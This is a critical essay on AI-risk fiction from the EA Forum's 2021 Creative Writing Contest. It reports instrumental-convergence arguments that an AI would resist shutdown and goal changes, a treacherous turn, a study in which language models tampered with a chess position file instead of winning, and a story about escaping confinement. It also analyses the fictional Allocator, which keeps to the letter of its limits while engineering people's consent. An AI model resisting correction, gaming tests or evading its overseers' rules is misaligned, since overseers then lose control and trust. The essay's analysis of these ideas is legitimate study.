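# AI stories in the Effective Altruism Forum's 2021 Creative Writing Contest

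## The contest and its call for a new story about AI risk, September to October 2021

The Creative Writing Contest was a competition for short fiction and creative nonfiction that Aaron Gertler ran on the Effective Altruism Forum in the autumn of 2021. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to use evidence and reason to help others as much as possible, and the EA Forum is its main discussion site. Gertler worked for the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which builds and moderates the Forum. It also runs conferences and supports hundreds of local groups, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What is CEA?*

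Entrants could write about anything that conveyed the movement's core idea. Gertler listed five suggestions for people who wanted a starting point, and only one was about a particular cause, the risks of advanced AI. He asked for a story about those risks that could replace the best-known one, in which a machine whose goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world into them.

### Why fiction, and on what terms

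Gertler (2021) announced the contest on 12 September in *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest*, which called stories a key part of how EA had grown and gave four examples. Gertler thought Peter Singer's essay *The Drowning Child and the Expanding Circle*, on what we owe to strangers far away, had probably done more to launch the movement than any other piece of writing. People had read *500 Million, But Not A Single One More*, a tribute to the eradication of smallpox, aloud to conference halls. Nick Bostrom's *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant*, in which a man-eating dragon stands for ageing, seemed to have influenced a prominent entrepreneur who later gave tens of millions of dollars to related causes. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's very long fan fiction about a Harry who thinks like a scientist, had introduced many readers to careful reasoning and to AI risk.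 Gertler gave no figures for these effects, and because all four examples were successes, they don't show how often stories fail to persuade.

The Harry Potter book was also an example of what Gertler wanted to move away from. Rational fiction, in which characters solve problems by thinking clearly, often carried EA ideas but spread them over dozens of chapters. Gertler wanted pieces that strangers could finish in one sitting and that might lead them to look for more. He set no word limit, but warned that the harder a work was to read in one sitting, the less likely it was to win.

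The contest accepted fan fiction, comics and poems, though Gertler thought a poem would have to be especially good because so few people read poetry for fun. People could submit as many pieces as they liked, including old ones, and could also enter other people's work. If a piece entered this way won a prize, the referrer would get $150, or $50 for an honorable mention, on top of whatever the author received. Entries were to be posted on the Forum under a contest tag. Readers could vote and comment on them, but the judges would ignore karma, the score from those votes. Gertler extended the deadline by two weeks, to 29 October, after a few people said the time seemed short.

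CEA provided the first $10,000 of prize money, and a donor, Owen Cotton-Barratt, added $12,000. The enlarged pool was to fund a first prize of $10,000, two second prizes of $3,000, four third prizes of $1,000 and eight honorable mentions of $250. If a story won first prize, at least one second prize had to go to nonfiction, and vice versa.

The contest had five judges. Kelsey Piper wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox. Alexander Wales (*Worth the Candle*), DaystarEld (*Pokemon: The Origin of Species*) and Alicorn were known for web fiction, much of it close to EA in spirit. Gertler, the fifth judge, described himself as someone who mostly wrote procedural Forum posts but read a lot. They were sensible choices to assess this kind of writing, but it was less clear that they could judge what would interest a reader who had never heard of effective altruism, since all five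 already knew its ideas well.

### Complaints about the format

Within two days, writers pointed out that entering the contest could make a story harder to sell. WSCFriedman, a commenter who was trying to sell fantasy and science fiction, explained that publishers treat anything a search engine can find as already published. A story posted on the Forum would become a reprint, which few magazines buy, usually at about a seventh of the price of a new story. An author who lost the contest would have little chance of selling the story, whereas one rejected by a magazine can submit it to another. Friedman liked the contest and considered the personal cost negligible, but thought the profit motive might discourage writers from entering.

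Gertler first suggested that authors who didn't win could turn their posts back into hidden drafts. Friedman doubted this would help, since most publishers consider a story already published even if it ran only once, in an obscure magazine with ten buyers. On 30 September another writer, Ideopunk, said they probably wouldn't enter without a way to submit privately. The next day, Gertler opened a form for private submissions and promised to publish only the winners.

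The story that won first prize was submitted through the form, as Gertler (2021) disclosed in *Creative Writing Contest* with the results in December. Entrants who submitted privately and lost never had to post their work on the Forum, so the losing AI stories there may not be all of them.

The first version of the rules encouraged people referring other writers' work to paste in the full text, and commenters objected on copyright grounds the next morning. Stewart C Baker, a member of the American association of science fiction and fantasy writers, added that this could expose the original author to liability, since a magazine might still hold exclusive rights to a recent story. Gertler changed the rule so that people could post a full text only with the author's explicit permission or under a Creative Commons licence that allows commercial use. Otherwise, they could post only an excerpt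 and a link.

Some regulars did not want so much fiction on the front page. One of them, Linch, would have preferred entries as replies under a single post. Larks imagined newcomers arriving for serious discussion and finding "a strange version of AO3" (a large fan-fiction archive). Another commenter, maxeonyx, saw no reason to hide something cool happening on the Forum. Gertler kept separate posts for original work, because a whole story is awkward to read in a comment, and showed objectors how to filter out everything with the contest tag. He also opened a thread, *EA Forum Creative Writing Contest*, where people could recommend work that had first appeared elsewhere by leaving a link.

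That thread makes the number of entries harder to interpret. A month after the launch, Gertler reported 44 submissions in a progress update (*Creative Writing Contest*, 2021), counting recommendations on the thread as well as tagged posts and private entries. The recommendations included a two-sentence story from Twitter and Yudkowsky's already well-known *That Alien Message*, so the 44 submissions were not all new stories. On 6 November, a week after the contest closed, he said each judge had about 35 submissions. The total can't be calculated from that figure, because the judges divided the entries between them, each passing a few favourites on to the others, and Gertler did not say how many judges read each piece.

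### What the paperclips were for

The paperclip maximizer, the example Gertler hoped to retire, is older than the effective altruism movement. According to *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*, an entry in the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and AI, Yudkowsky first mentioned it on a mailing list. Paperclips suited the example because nobody is likely to build a machine to maximize them and because, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, they don't stir people's feelings.

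Bostrom (2003), then a philosopher at Oxford, put the example into an academic paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is about superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field. He wanted to stop readers from assuming that such a mind would have human motives. Its sole goal could be something arbitrary, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Later he imagined well-meaning programmers who build this machine because they make a big mistake in designing its goal system. It turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

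*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the two claims that turn this cartoon into an argument. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. The two can be combined because a search for the best plan can serve any purpose, so a good planner can plan for paperclips as well as for human welfare.

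Bostrom argued that even a brilliant machine might not notice that paperclips are worthless. He reasoned that even if there are moral facts, and even if fully grasping them would move anyone to act on them, a machine might plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which calls the paperclip maximizer a "stock example", draws the practical lesson that training a very capable system does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or avoid power.

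Orthogonality implies only that an AI could have odd goals. The danger comes from what Bostrom called instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Suppose an AI's goal is to make paperclips. It will make more of them if it keeps running and keeps that goal, so it has reason to avoid shutdown and to block any change to its goals. It also has reason to seek greater intelligence, better technology, and more matter and energy. Even without hating people, it has reason to harm them, because they might interfere and are made of atoms it could use.

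Even a small target may not stop an AI from acquiring resources. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then keep acquiring resources to recheck the count and confirm that each one meets the specification. Each check adds less value than the last, but an AI with no other goal will keep checking.

People dispute how much this proves. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns which combinations are logically possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a later post on the EA Forum, argues that people in the movement slide from that modest claim to larger ones. One is that hostile AI is reasonably likely. Another is that intelligence and goals have almost nothing to do with each other, which would make a friendly AI very unlikely. The post also reports its author's two informal polls on what people took the thesis to mean. In one, 14 of 16 respondents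 chose the option of little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In the other, which was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose mere possibility. With so few respondents and such ambiguous wording, the polls show little except that the term was confusing.

Sceptics can now point to language models as a concrete case. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that orthogonality does not apply to these models, because they absorb human values as they learn to imitate human argument. According to the paper, a model asked to design a system that maximises paperclip production would look for machinery and raw materials and would never suggest feeding people to the factory. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) follows the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini in arguing that language models' moral understanding makes them much less likely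 to exploit a badly stated goal.

None of this refutes the thesis as Bostrom worded it, because the thesis is about which minds are possible, and no number of well-behaved chatbots could disprove it. It does cast doubt on his passing remark that an AI with a simple goal, such as making paperclips, would be easier to build than one with human-like values, at least for systems that learn from human writing. But a model can learn what people value without reliably acting on it, and a sensible answer to a question about factories is better evidence that it has learned this than that it will act on it.

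### Wagner's defence of paperclips

Gertler suggested a story "catchy enough to finally knock out paperclips", adding "Please?" in brackets. Jackson Wagner, an entrant who later won one of the second prizes, posted the most considered reply on 28 October, the day before the deadline and too late to influence many entries.

Wagner suspected that nothing could replace the paperclip example, which might already offer the best available trade-off between how easily a story spreads and how much it teaches. He compared it to a koan, a Zen riddle that sounds ridiculous until the student has understood something. Someone who assumes that a brilliant machine must have sensible goals will find one obsessed with paperclips absurd. That absurdity forces the reader to see that intelligence doesn't guarantee sensible goals, and then the story makes sense.

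He argued that more believable plots lose this. His examples were an AI that makes everyone ever happier until it starts stimulating their pleasure directly, and an unsafe AI that comes out of an arms race between great powers. Both resemble familiar films about evil robots, mad scientists and genies who grant tricky wishes. Audiences follow such plots easily but come away with a moral about villains or comeuppance instead of the intended lesson, that AI safety is "literally a technical problem".

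So Wagner proposed that writers instead give people something to read after they have heard about paperclips. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, had written detailed future histories in which AI slowly derails humanity. Wagner considered these long, very sophisticated and at the most realistic end of the range. He saw room between them and the paperclip example for immersive, well-made stories of medium length and moderate realism. He thought a simple game might also work, since the paperclip example had already been made into a good one.

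The advice was good, but the koan theory has a weakness, because readers can still find a familiar plot in a story about an absurd object. According to LessWrong, many people understood the paperclip machine as one that somebody had told to make paperclips, so that the fault lay in the request. Yudkowsky has since said he meant that the designers give the AI some other goal, and its internal processes settle on one that looks completely arbitrary to humans. The popular version is very close to the genie story that Wagner wanted to avoid. Bostrom had encouraged that reading himself in 2003, when he ended his paragraph on paperclips and false utopias with a warning to be careful what we wish for.

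Wagner has been right so far about the staying power of paperclips. In September 2026, ABC News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) still mentioned paper clip factories alongside engineered disease and nuclear war. Two weeks later, Engelsberg Ideas' *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (2026) criticized such thought experiments for revealing less about AI than about our own intuitions and fears.

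## AI stories that were entered but won no prize, autumn 2021

At least five entries that touched on AI won no prize, according to the list of winners that Gertler published in December. They were two fables about wishes, a set of limericks, a story in which a genie meets a robot, and a very long story about a utopia that machines look after.

Three of the five stories have a spirit who grants wishes. In a wish fable, the spirit stands for an AI and the wish for the instruction somebody gives it. Writers understandably like the form because readers already know that wishes go wrong, but Wagner complained that this made genie plots too familiar.

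### Two bottles and two brothers

The fullest of the wish fables is about a dark green bottle. Two bottles are rumoured to lie in caverns under the desert beside the kingdom of Tralburg, each holding an old spirit that can grant any wish. King Tralburg III, a kind man, hopes to cure every disease and feed everyone. His adviser Luren points out that selfish people may want the spirits too, so the kingdom should reach them first. Another adviser, Sara, answers that if everybody thinks this way they will race, and someone in a hurry may make a trivial or dangerous wish. The king sends patrols to keep out every rival group and kingdom so that his own people can search at a reasonable pace.

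The king abandons his caution soon afterward, when explorers find the entrance and Luren argues that people suffer with every moment of delay. He rides out that afternoon. In the cavern he reaches for the dark green bottle, whose frosted glass hides the spirit inside, but Sara stops him. The other bottle is clear and holds a lavender spirit with gentle eyes. When the king touches the green glass, he sees a ruler whose golden touch turns his daughter into a statue, and a queen who wishes for happy subjects and gets a spirit that hooks their faces into permanent smiles. When he touches the clear glass, he sees a billion people flourishing. He now knows which spirit to trust, but he says, "Let us wait a while before we make our wish," because he wants to get it right.

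In a note at the end, the author explains that the fable illustrates four risks from advanced AI. Sara's objection to hurrying corresponds to the risk that competing groups race and neglect safety. Luren's fear of selfish wishers corresponds to people using AI for bad ends, such as winning a war. The frosted bottle represents a badly built system that completes its task in a way nobody wanted, which the author compares to a chess program that hacks the game instead of learning to play well. The king's decision to wait corresponds to the risk of badly stated goals, since even a reliable system can do harm if people ask it for the wrong thing.

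A later experiment supports the chess comparison. In 2025 Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, told language models to beat a strong chess engine, and some of them tampered with the file recording the position instead of outplaying the engine.

Other parts of the fable are too easy. The race stops because Tralburg, the richest and most powerful kingdom, fences off and patrols the desert, and happens to have a good king. People in the neighbouring kingdoms might have said the patrols meant Tralburg had won the race.

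The glass is the story's main convenience, though, because the king can touch it to find out which spirit is safe. AI developers have no such test. They can watch how a system behaves, but a system with bad goals might also behave well if it had worked out that people were testing it. They can try to look inside, but they will find billions of numbers rather than visions like the king's. Telling safe systems from dangerous ones is a large part of AI safety research, and the king does it in a moment. He also doesn't have to make a safe spirit, because one of the two he finds is already safe.

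This leaves it unclear what the king is waiting for. The clear spirit pays attention to the intention behind a wish, so clumsy wording shouldn't matter. He still has to work out what he wants for his people, but that is more a question of ethics than of engineering.

The other wish fable is about that question. Twin brothers find a lamp, and the genie offers them one wish each. Ian asks to have everything he wishes for, whenever he wishes it, and Augustin asks to have the right wishes. Five years later Ian lives in a palace, has barely moved, and can hardly resist anything. Augustin is fit and composed, and when Ian offers him anything in the world, he asks for water. Ian envies him. Augustin then admits that he has only ever envied Ian for one thing: "at least, you could have changed your wishes."

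Its author explained that the fable began as a case for getting things right before getting things, and turned into a worry about getting only what is right. The brothers stand for two kinds of AI: narrow systems that let us have whatever we want, and a general one that decides what we should want for our own good. Those labels don't fit very well, because narrow AI usually means a system that can do only a few kinds of task, and Ian's genie can do anything. The brothers' wishes differ mainly in that Ian gets a genie that obeys him, while his brother gets guidance.

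Still, Augustin's last line raises a problem that the king never faces. Suppose people did give a machine a correct account of what they ought to want, and it held them to that account. They might then discover that they could no longer change their minds. (If all of Augustin's wishes are right, his wish to be able to change them is presumably right too, in which case the genie has let him down.)

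### Is the genie the wrong picture?

One commenter raised a more basic objection to the form in *AI Fables*, a LessWrong discussion of stories like these. The commenter warned against "neutral-genie stories", in which the AI does what you asked but not what you wanted. The commenter had written about such genies before deep learning took over, when it still seemed possible that people would control an AI's preferences. Now, the commenter argued, these stories direct attention to a situation nobody knows how to reach, because we can't give a superintelligence particular wants or orders that still hold when it becomes smarter. Another commenter disagreed and thought the stories important because they show that you have to get your wish right.

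Both have a point, but about different systems. People already give AI systems instructions and sometimes get a literal result they didn't want, and a genie illustrates that fairly well. The first commenter was thinking of machines far beyond human ability, with which the trouble starts before anyone makes a wish. The objection applies most to the twins' fable, whose genie reliably grants whatever the brothers ask. It applies less to the king's fable, because the spirit in the frosted bottle would corrupt any wish, however carefully he worded it.

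*An AI Safety Limerick* is three limericks, one of which comes close to the first commenter's worry. Somebody designs a program to benefit mankind, it learns, it "treacherously" turns, and in the last line the speaker regrets that it wasn't aligned. In Bostrom's usage, a treacherous turn happens when an AI with bad goals behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough to get away with it. On that reading, the problem is that the program had the wrong goals all along, whatever its designers intended, rather than that somebody misworded a wish. Learning gave the program the means to act on those goals.

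The limericks' author had evidently read the contest rules, because Gertler's warning about poetry appears above the verses. Another of the three limericks is about information too dangerous to share, and a black bar covers its last line.

### A robot that wants nothing more

The engineer and entrepreneur Louis Rosenberg entered *Metal or Mortal* (2020), which had already appeared in *Andromeda Magazine*. The story is narrated by a genie, and an AI receives the wishes.

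Aldamar, a genie, has been waiting 475 years since his last false alarm when somebody digs up his silver lamp and wipes it clean. He makes his grand speech about three wishes, but the finder only glances up and goes back to testing the metal. The finder is a Cyberdroid, a salvage robot built by other robots, whose earliest ancestors were made by humans. The hot desert around them is central France in midwinter. Humans have overheated the Earth, and the few who remain can live only at the highest elevations.

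The robot has come for seventeen ounces of pure silver. It crushes the lamp into a ball and walks off. Aldamar offers it a mountain of silver, then anything under the sun, but it isn't interested. He calls it a liar and says humans can't have made it in their own image, because he has never met one who turned down a wish. The last man he dealt with asked for so much gold that it burst a wooden silo and crushed him and his two sons. The robot replies that its kind has fixed many serious bugs. Aldamar concludes that he has met a real human being, possibly the most genuine one ever.

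The story reverses the usual warning about AI. Greed is the design fault, and the machines have removed it from themselves while people still have it. This works well as a joke about people, but as a claim about AI it conflicts with Bostrom's argument that agents with almost any goal have reason to gather resources. The robot says that its kind works for the survival and wellbeing of present and future generations, and that silver is critical for survival, so it ought to want the mountain. It could have asked the genie to cool the planet, which would also have helped the humans on their mountaintops. Rosenberg presents the refusal as wisdom, but turning down three unlimited wishes seems rather negligent by the standards of a forum about doing as much good as possible.

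The bug fixes are also hard to explain. A machine that only wanted more would have no reason to make itself want less, because by its own standards that would be a loss. It would do so only if it already cared more about something else, such as survival, and found that greed got in the way. So the early robots must already have had that better goal, and Rosenberg doesn't say where it came from. The robots work for themselves, and this one has never met a human, but he doesn't say what they did while humanity dwindled.

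### A utopia with caretakers

*The Adventure*, by Stuart Armstrong, is about superintelligent machines that look after people. Armstrong worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Calum Chace, introducing *a Guest Post by Stuart Armstrong*, described him as probably best known for work with DeepMind on how to stop an AI from resisting shutdown. At about 15,000 words, the story is long for a contest that wanted pieces people could read in one sitting.

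Utopias are hard to write because characters need something to struggle with. *The Challenge of Writing Utopia*, a LessWrong post, lists the usual solutions: the perfect society is a fake, it still has problems to solve, or it has an outside enemy, as in Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. The post instead describes trying to write a genuine utopia that people would enjoy living in. Much of the trouble in *The Adventure* comes from what its hero does to his own mind.

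Grant, an old man, dies in pain while his daughter is stuck at an airport. He wakes up young, and within seconds he is chasing small, rude goblins through a museum with a butterfly net. He learns from the displays he passes that people created AI in 2061 and that governments merged into a single AI state, called the Adventure, in mid-2063. Inhuman superintelligences nicknamed the Powers oversee it. A cryonics service froze Grant when he died, and his granddaughter, who has since made herself vastly more intelligent, arranged the chase so he would enjoy being alive before he thought to be frightened. He soon works out that he and the museum exist inside a computer simulation.

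During the chase he eats a sweet labelled "Happiness". It gives him more joy than he has ever known, and he goes on calmly checking his bag of goblins. Tiny rises and dips in the joy keep him pursuing his goals, while the sweet dulls the parts of his brain that would get used to the feeling or fail to cope with it. When the effect wears off, he remembers how strong the joy was but doesn't long for it.

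Wagner's examples of overfamiliar plots included an AI that makes people happier until it starts stimulating their pleasure directly. Armstrong suggests that direct pleasure need not be a trap if it leaves people active and without a craving. But a technology that can remove the longing from a memory could presumably remove other things too, such as the wish to object.

Grant tires of lessons and demands full control of his own mind. His granddaughter warns him, then gives him a laptop with menus for his emotions and hormones. He sensibly starts by making himself a little more cautious. This makes him think of further dangers and decide that the increase was too small, so he keeps adding more. By the time she comes back, his one-room castle has become a fortress hundreds of kilometres long, with nuclear weapons and a dozen decoy Grants, and he is shivering inside giant robot armour. She restores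 his old personality.

The story's best idea applies to any mind that can rewrite itself. Each change seemed prudent to Grant when he made it, but it also altered the judgment he would use for the next one. Bostrom argued that an AI would have reason to protect its goals from change, but that wouldn't have saved Grant, who never set out to change his goals. He wanted to be safe and adjusted only how much he worried about it.

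Grant's granddaughter defends the reset by telling him that most moral systems approve of it, as would about 98% of the Adventure's subcultures, and that his freezing contract allows it. In a few more hours nothing recognisably human would have remained, and what was left would have lost its rights. She also predicts that he will give his permission afterwards, and he does. But he realises that if he were the sort of man who would refuse, she wouldn't have let him go mad in that way. His consent is worth less because she could predict his answer and arrange events to suit.

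The rule about rights also applies to Boon, a new mind whose scenes alternate with Grant's. Boon comes into existence with no senses and a lot of knowledge it can't account for. It works out that it only just counts as human. If it changes much further, it will lose its rights and the Powers could use it for purposes of efficiency, though Boon thinks they would probably just reset it. A mind's protection in this utopia therefore depends on how closely it resembles a human mind. A conscious AI of some other kind would be unprotected, and Armstrong doesn't defend the rule.

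When Boon finally receives a flood of information, it notices that somebody is selecting it to slant its picture of humanity. The information is true, but Boon reasons that in a world this large, selected truths are as bad as falsehoods. It defends itself by modelling what people are like, designing an ideal society for them, and comparing that society with the world it observes. The manipulator is Prometheus333, an intelligence that helps run space colonisation and wants humans to have more independence from the Powers, who permitted the attempt to manipulate Boon. The two settle the matter by blending their values on this issue, with 37% from Boon, 56% from Prometheus333 and 7% from the average consensus.

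Boon's reasoning ought to worry Grant. At a party he learns that the Powers put accurate knowledge in the back of people's minds, so that almost nobody can truly believe anything false about important matters. A guest demonstrates by saying untrue things about the Powers, and Grant feels the corrections arrive. Then she says that the Powers could kill everyone in an instant, and no correction comes. Grant concludes that this is true, or at least that the Powers don't mind his believing it. He can check on his rulers only through what they let him know, and in that respect he is worse off than the king, who had two bottles to compare.

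Grant spends the following years on adventures. He crosses a desert full of killer sandworms to join a political city that is partly digital and partly the real Rome. He has his granddaughter take away his pain. He argues that humanity should divert some of its effort from spreading across the universe to exploring its own solar system, even if this slightly sets back the wider expansion, and through this campaign he becomes the first man to walk on the dwarf planet Eris. There he realises that Boon, who runs the colonisation, is an extrapolation of Grant's own mind, created in the second he revived and acting as his hidden guardian. The two agree to join. Then they notice a discarded rocket booster where nobody should have landed, and the story ends with them wondering about it.

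Armstrong doesn't explain how people went from creating AI in 2061 to living under benevolent superintelligences about two years later. Grant learns of the change from displays on a museum wall. Leaving this out is reasonable in a story about what success might be like, but it means readers won't learn how to make the Powers care about people.

### Older works that readers nominated

A few of the works that people recommended in Gertler's thread concerned AI. Bostrom's *Letter from Utopia* (2008) is only slightly about AI. Its writer is a possible future self of the reader, and some of the writer's companions are artificial persons whom humans might one day create. The letter urges people to conquer death, enlarge their minds and become capable of much greater joy. It also gives advice that would have helped Grant, to go easy on "paradise-engineering" until you have the wisdom to do it right.

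Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* is much more directly about AI. An unusually clever humanity discovers that its universe is a simulation run by beings who think far more slowly than humans. From a few frames of video, the humans work out the physics of the outside world, and they eventually break into it. They stand for an AI whose makers believe they have safely confined it. Because the reader is on the humans' side, the escape seems natural and even justified, which makes it easier to see why confinement might fail. Commenters also mentioned Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide*, a long story more concerned with the complexity of human values.

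The story of the king and his bottles most closely resembles Bostrom's fable of the sparrows, which opens his book *Superintelligence*. Some sparrows decide that an owl would be useful for building nests and keeping watch for the cat, so they go looking for an egg. One of them, Scronkfinkle, thinks they should first learn how to tame owls. The others reply that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait. The few who stay behind to work on taming soon find it very difficult without an owl to practise on. Bostrom doesn't say what happens next. The fable describes the situation of AI developers better than the king's story does, because the sparrows can't learn an owl's character by touching the shell and will have to raise whatever hatches.

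## The AI stories among the prize winners, December 2021

Gertler announced fifteen winners on 26 December 2021, eight weeks after the deadline, and apologised for having been the slowest judge.

| Prize | Work | Author |
|---|---|---|
| First, $10,000 | *The Unweaving of a Beautiful Thing* | atb |
| Second, $3,000 | *Do Good Better* | Andrew Kao |
| Second, $3,000 | *Counting the Living* | apprenticebard |
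| Second, $3,000 | *The Toba Supervolcanic Eruption* | Jackson Wagner |
| Third, $1,000 | *The Detection* | Raymond D |
| Third, $1,000 | *I See Dead Kids* | Eneasz Brodski |
| Third, $1,000 | *Noumenon* | Ben Stewart |
| Honorable mention, $250 | *The Sorcerer in Chains* | Swimmer |
| Honorable mention, $250 | *Brighter than Today* | Raymond Arnold (referred by Dancer) |
| Honorable mention, $250 | *3524* | Andrew Smith |
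| Honorable mention, $250 | *A Social History of Shoes* | Lawrence Newport |
| Honorable mention, $250 | *Via Negativa* | Anonymous Lemur |
| Honorable mention, $250 | *What You Do* | Justis |
| Honorable mention, $250 | *Utopia, LOL?* | Jamie Wahls (referred by Andrew Clough) |
| Honorable mention, $250 | *The Reset Button* | Joshua Ingle |

Gertler awarded $24,000 in prizes instead of the planned $22,000 (10,000 + 3 × 3,000 + 3 × 1,000 + 8 × 250). He had promised at least one second prize to nonfiction, but two stories tied for second place. He gave second prizes to both stories and to the highest-scoring piece of nonfiction, and gave three third prizes instead of four. Two of the honorable mentions were referrals, which at $50 each would add another $100.

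The nonfiction winner was Wagner, who had advised other entrants on how to write about AI. Gertler's tag page for the contest labels Wagner's piece on the Toba supervolcano "Creative Nonfiction".

At least two of the fifteen winners concern AI. Stewart's *Noumenon*, which treats AI as one of several threats to humanity, won a third prize. *Utopia, LOL?*, which is about life under a superintelligence, got an honorable mention. Together they earned $1,250, about 5% of the prize money. Gertler's announcement gave no reasons for individual prizes, so the placings don't show what the judges thought of AI as a subject.

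### A disturbance that begins in 1956

The heroine of *Noumenon* is Alice, an astrophysicist interested in lumiqs, faint specks of light high above the Earth that astronomers can see only through lenses coated with rhodium, a rare metal. Humans are the only animals that give them off. Most astronomers consider them a nuisance and adjust their lenses every few weeks to filter them out. Alice realises that the records of those adjustments amount to more than a century of measurements. She collects the records from every observatory she can and finds that the lights are fading, in sudden drops and partial recoveries.

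One sharp drop falls in late September 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. Another coincides with the Cuban Missile Crisis. A long unstable period starts in September 1933, the year the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Climate change accounts for much of the gradual decline. After Alice allows for all this, a subtler disturbance remains, beginning in 1956. She connects it with that year's summer workshop at Dartmouth, which founded artificial intelligence as a field, and then matches later dips to later milestones in AI. She concludes that each lumiq corresponds to a person who might live in the future, and that the lights dim when humanity's prospects worsen.

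Choosing 1956 is bold, because the programs of that year threatened nobody. But no atomic bomb existed in 1933 either, and Stewart seems to date both dangers from when the idea first appeared. Alice's detective work is less convincing, because she finds the AI signal last, in noisy data, by looking for milestones that fit. AI has had many milestones and her graph has many dips, so some would line up by chance.

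Decades later the sky is bright again, and AI has kept advancing, safely and under fair governance. Stewart covers that progress in one sentence. His author's note is about how many people could live in the future and doesn't mention AI. The lumiqs are also as convenient as the king's glass bottles in the wish fable, since they give Alice a direct reading of a danger that real people can only estimate and argue about.

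### Charlie, Kit and Allocator

Wahls published *Utopia, LOL?* in Strange Horizons (2017), an online magazine of science fiction and fantasy, four years before Clough referred it to the contest, so the story wasn't written in answer to Gertler's call. Locus' *2017 Nebula Awards Ballot* (2018) lists it among six finalists for best short story. Professional members of the American association of science fiction and fantasy writers vote on the Nebulas, and Science Fiction Awards Database's *Jamie Wahls* records the nomination but no win. Rich Horton and Silvia Moreno-Garcia each reprinted the story in an anthology, according to Worlds Without End's *Utopia, LOL?*

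Kit, the young woman who narrates the story, is there with a towel when Charlie Wilcox comes out of a cryonics pod, shivering and coughing. Charlie assumes she has had a lot of training, but she has had none. An AI called Allocator chose her because she is enthusiastic and has exactly the right skills. Patience is one of her lowest scores, and she is very proud of waiting eleven seconds while invisible machines arrive to cure Charlie's cancer.

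She explains the future to him in one sentence that he can't follow. All humans are now uploads, minds that run as software. They run on Matryoshka brains, shells of computers nested around a star to use its energy, and live in trillions of simulated universes. Allocator, a "Friendly AI", presides over all of them. In Yudkowsky's usage, "friendly" means that an AI's goals are good for people, whether or not it acts friendly.

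Then a wall opens and Charlie sees what this has done to the Earth. Tiny machines have consumed nine-tenths of it to make more computers, and metal arms almost hide the sun. A tropical island floats above the remains as a nature reserve. Kit looks for an elephant and doesn't see one. From the outside this could be the paperclip catastrophe, except that people live inside the computers. Wahls shows how Bostrom's resource-gathering AI might look if its goal were a good one. Here, though, the demand for resources comes from people, who keep copying themselves and having children. Allocator treats reproduction as a central human value that it won't interfere with.

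Most of the universes are jokes, some of them good. In Bird Simulator, Charlie finds that he is a small bird and screams by text message. Allocator warns that at least two-thirds of the universes would traumatise a mind like Charlie's. One of these is Floor Tile Simulator, where people walk on you. It is among Kit's favourites, and she is serious about it, because as a tile she can see the causes of her own likes and dislikes and can finish a thought.

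Charlie chooses Middle-earth from a list on which Allocator has highlighted one option. He is delighted and introduces himself to the elves as "Charles-lemagne". Kit can hardly bear how mainstream it is. Allocator calculates that Charlie will stay about ten years and tells her to come back then.

When Allocator calls Kit back, she is a pipe-smoking detective who has no idea that she is Kit. Serious players block their other memories, live a whole life inside one universe, and believe that war and scarcity are normal. Kit said earlier that she might already be doing this and would have no way to know.

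By now Charlie is bored. He had wanted to fight orcs, but the elves just sat around being perfect. He and Kit spend a year as birds, and then he tells her he wants to be productive and benefit other people. Allocator offers him the job of piloting a probe to nearby stars to assess whether they could become human habitat, because the growing population needs more material for computers. He would be alone, with a one in five chance of never coming back.

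### The rules and how Allocator gets round them

Allocator can't do the job itself because its programmers, fearing it might annihilate humanity or worse, limited what it could do. It can't duplicate or create intelligences, leave its location, or extend its influence outside the solar system. It also can't infer consent. When it first asks Charlie whether he agrees to enter a simulation, he says "I suppose so" and then "Yeah", but it politely insists on a "Yes".

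These are reasonable things to forbid, and Allocator keeps to the wording of most of them while getting what it wants. For example, it says that even staying in touch with Charlie would break the limit on its influence, so he must travel alone. But it has picked him, built his probe, given him his instructions and led him to want to go. If he succeeds, people will spread to other stars as Allocator planned. Losing contact satisfies the rule, but Allocator still influences what happens outside the solar system, which is presumably what the programmers were trying to prevent.

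The ban on duplicating minds looks even weaker. Early in the story, Allocator explains that it knows which universe Kit will choose because it is running an identical copy of her mind and watching what she does. Kit asks it not to, and it replies, "I could not." Wahls never says what happens to the copy. Perhaps the ban covers only copies that go on to live independently, or perhaps he overlooked the conflict.

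The most interesting gap is in the consent rule, which makes Allocator wait for a clear yes but leaves it free to engineer one. Kit works this out just before Charlie accepts. She says Allocator probably thawed him for this mission and had her take him to Bird Simulator so that he would want a tamer world and then tire of it. Allocator agrees that this is all true. It had told Charlie that he would appreciate the world it highlighted more than any other, and it knew roughly when he would get bored there. After a few seconds, Charlie consents anyway.

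There is a fair case for taking him at his word, because he knows about the manipulation and the odds by the time he agrees. Many recruits know less about their employers. His wish to be useful also seems to be his own, though Allocator has used it.

A person's yes is normally evidence that something is good for them because they might have said no. But Allocator can predict people in detail years ahead, so it can ask only when it already knows they will agree. Charlie's yes then shows that Allocator predicts well, and adds little evidence that the mission is good for him. We would have to rely on Allocator's good intentions, and the programmers wrote the rule in case those failed. Asking permission is a much better safeguard against an AI that can't arrange to get a yes.

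### What Kit agrees to forget

As Charlie's probe leaves, Kit looks into the hangar, sees that almost all the other probes have gone too, and realizes that she has done this many times. Wahls foreshadows this earlier, when Kit is afraid for Charlie before Allocator mentions any danger and wonders how she could have known.

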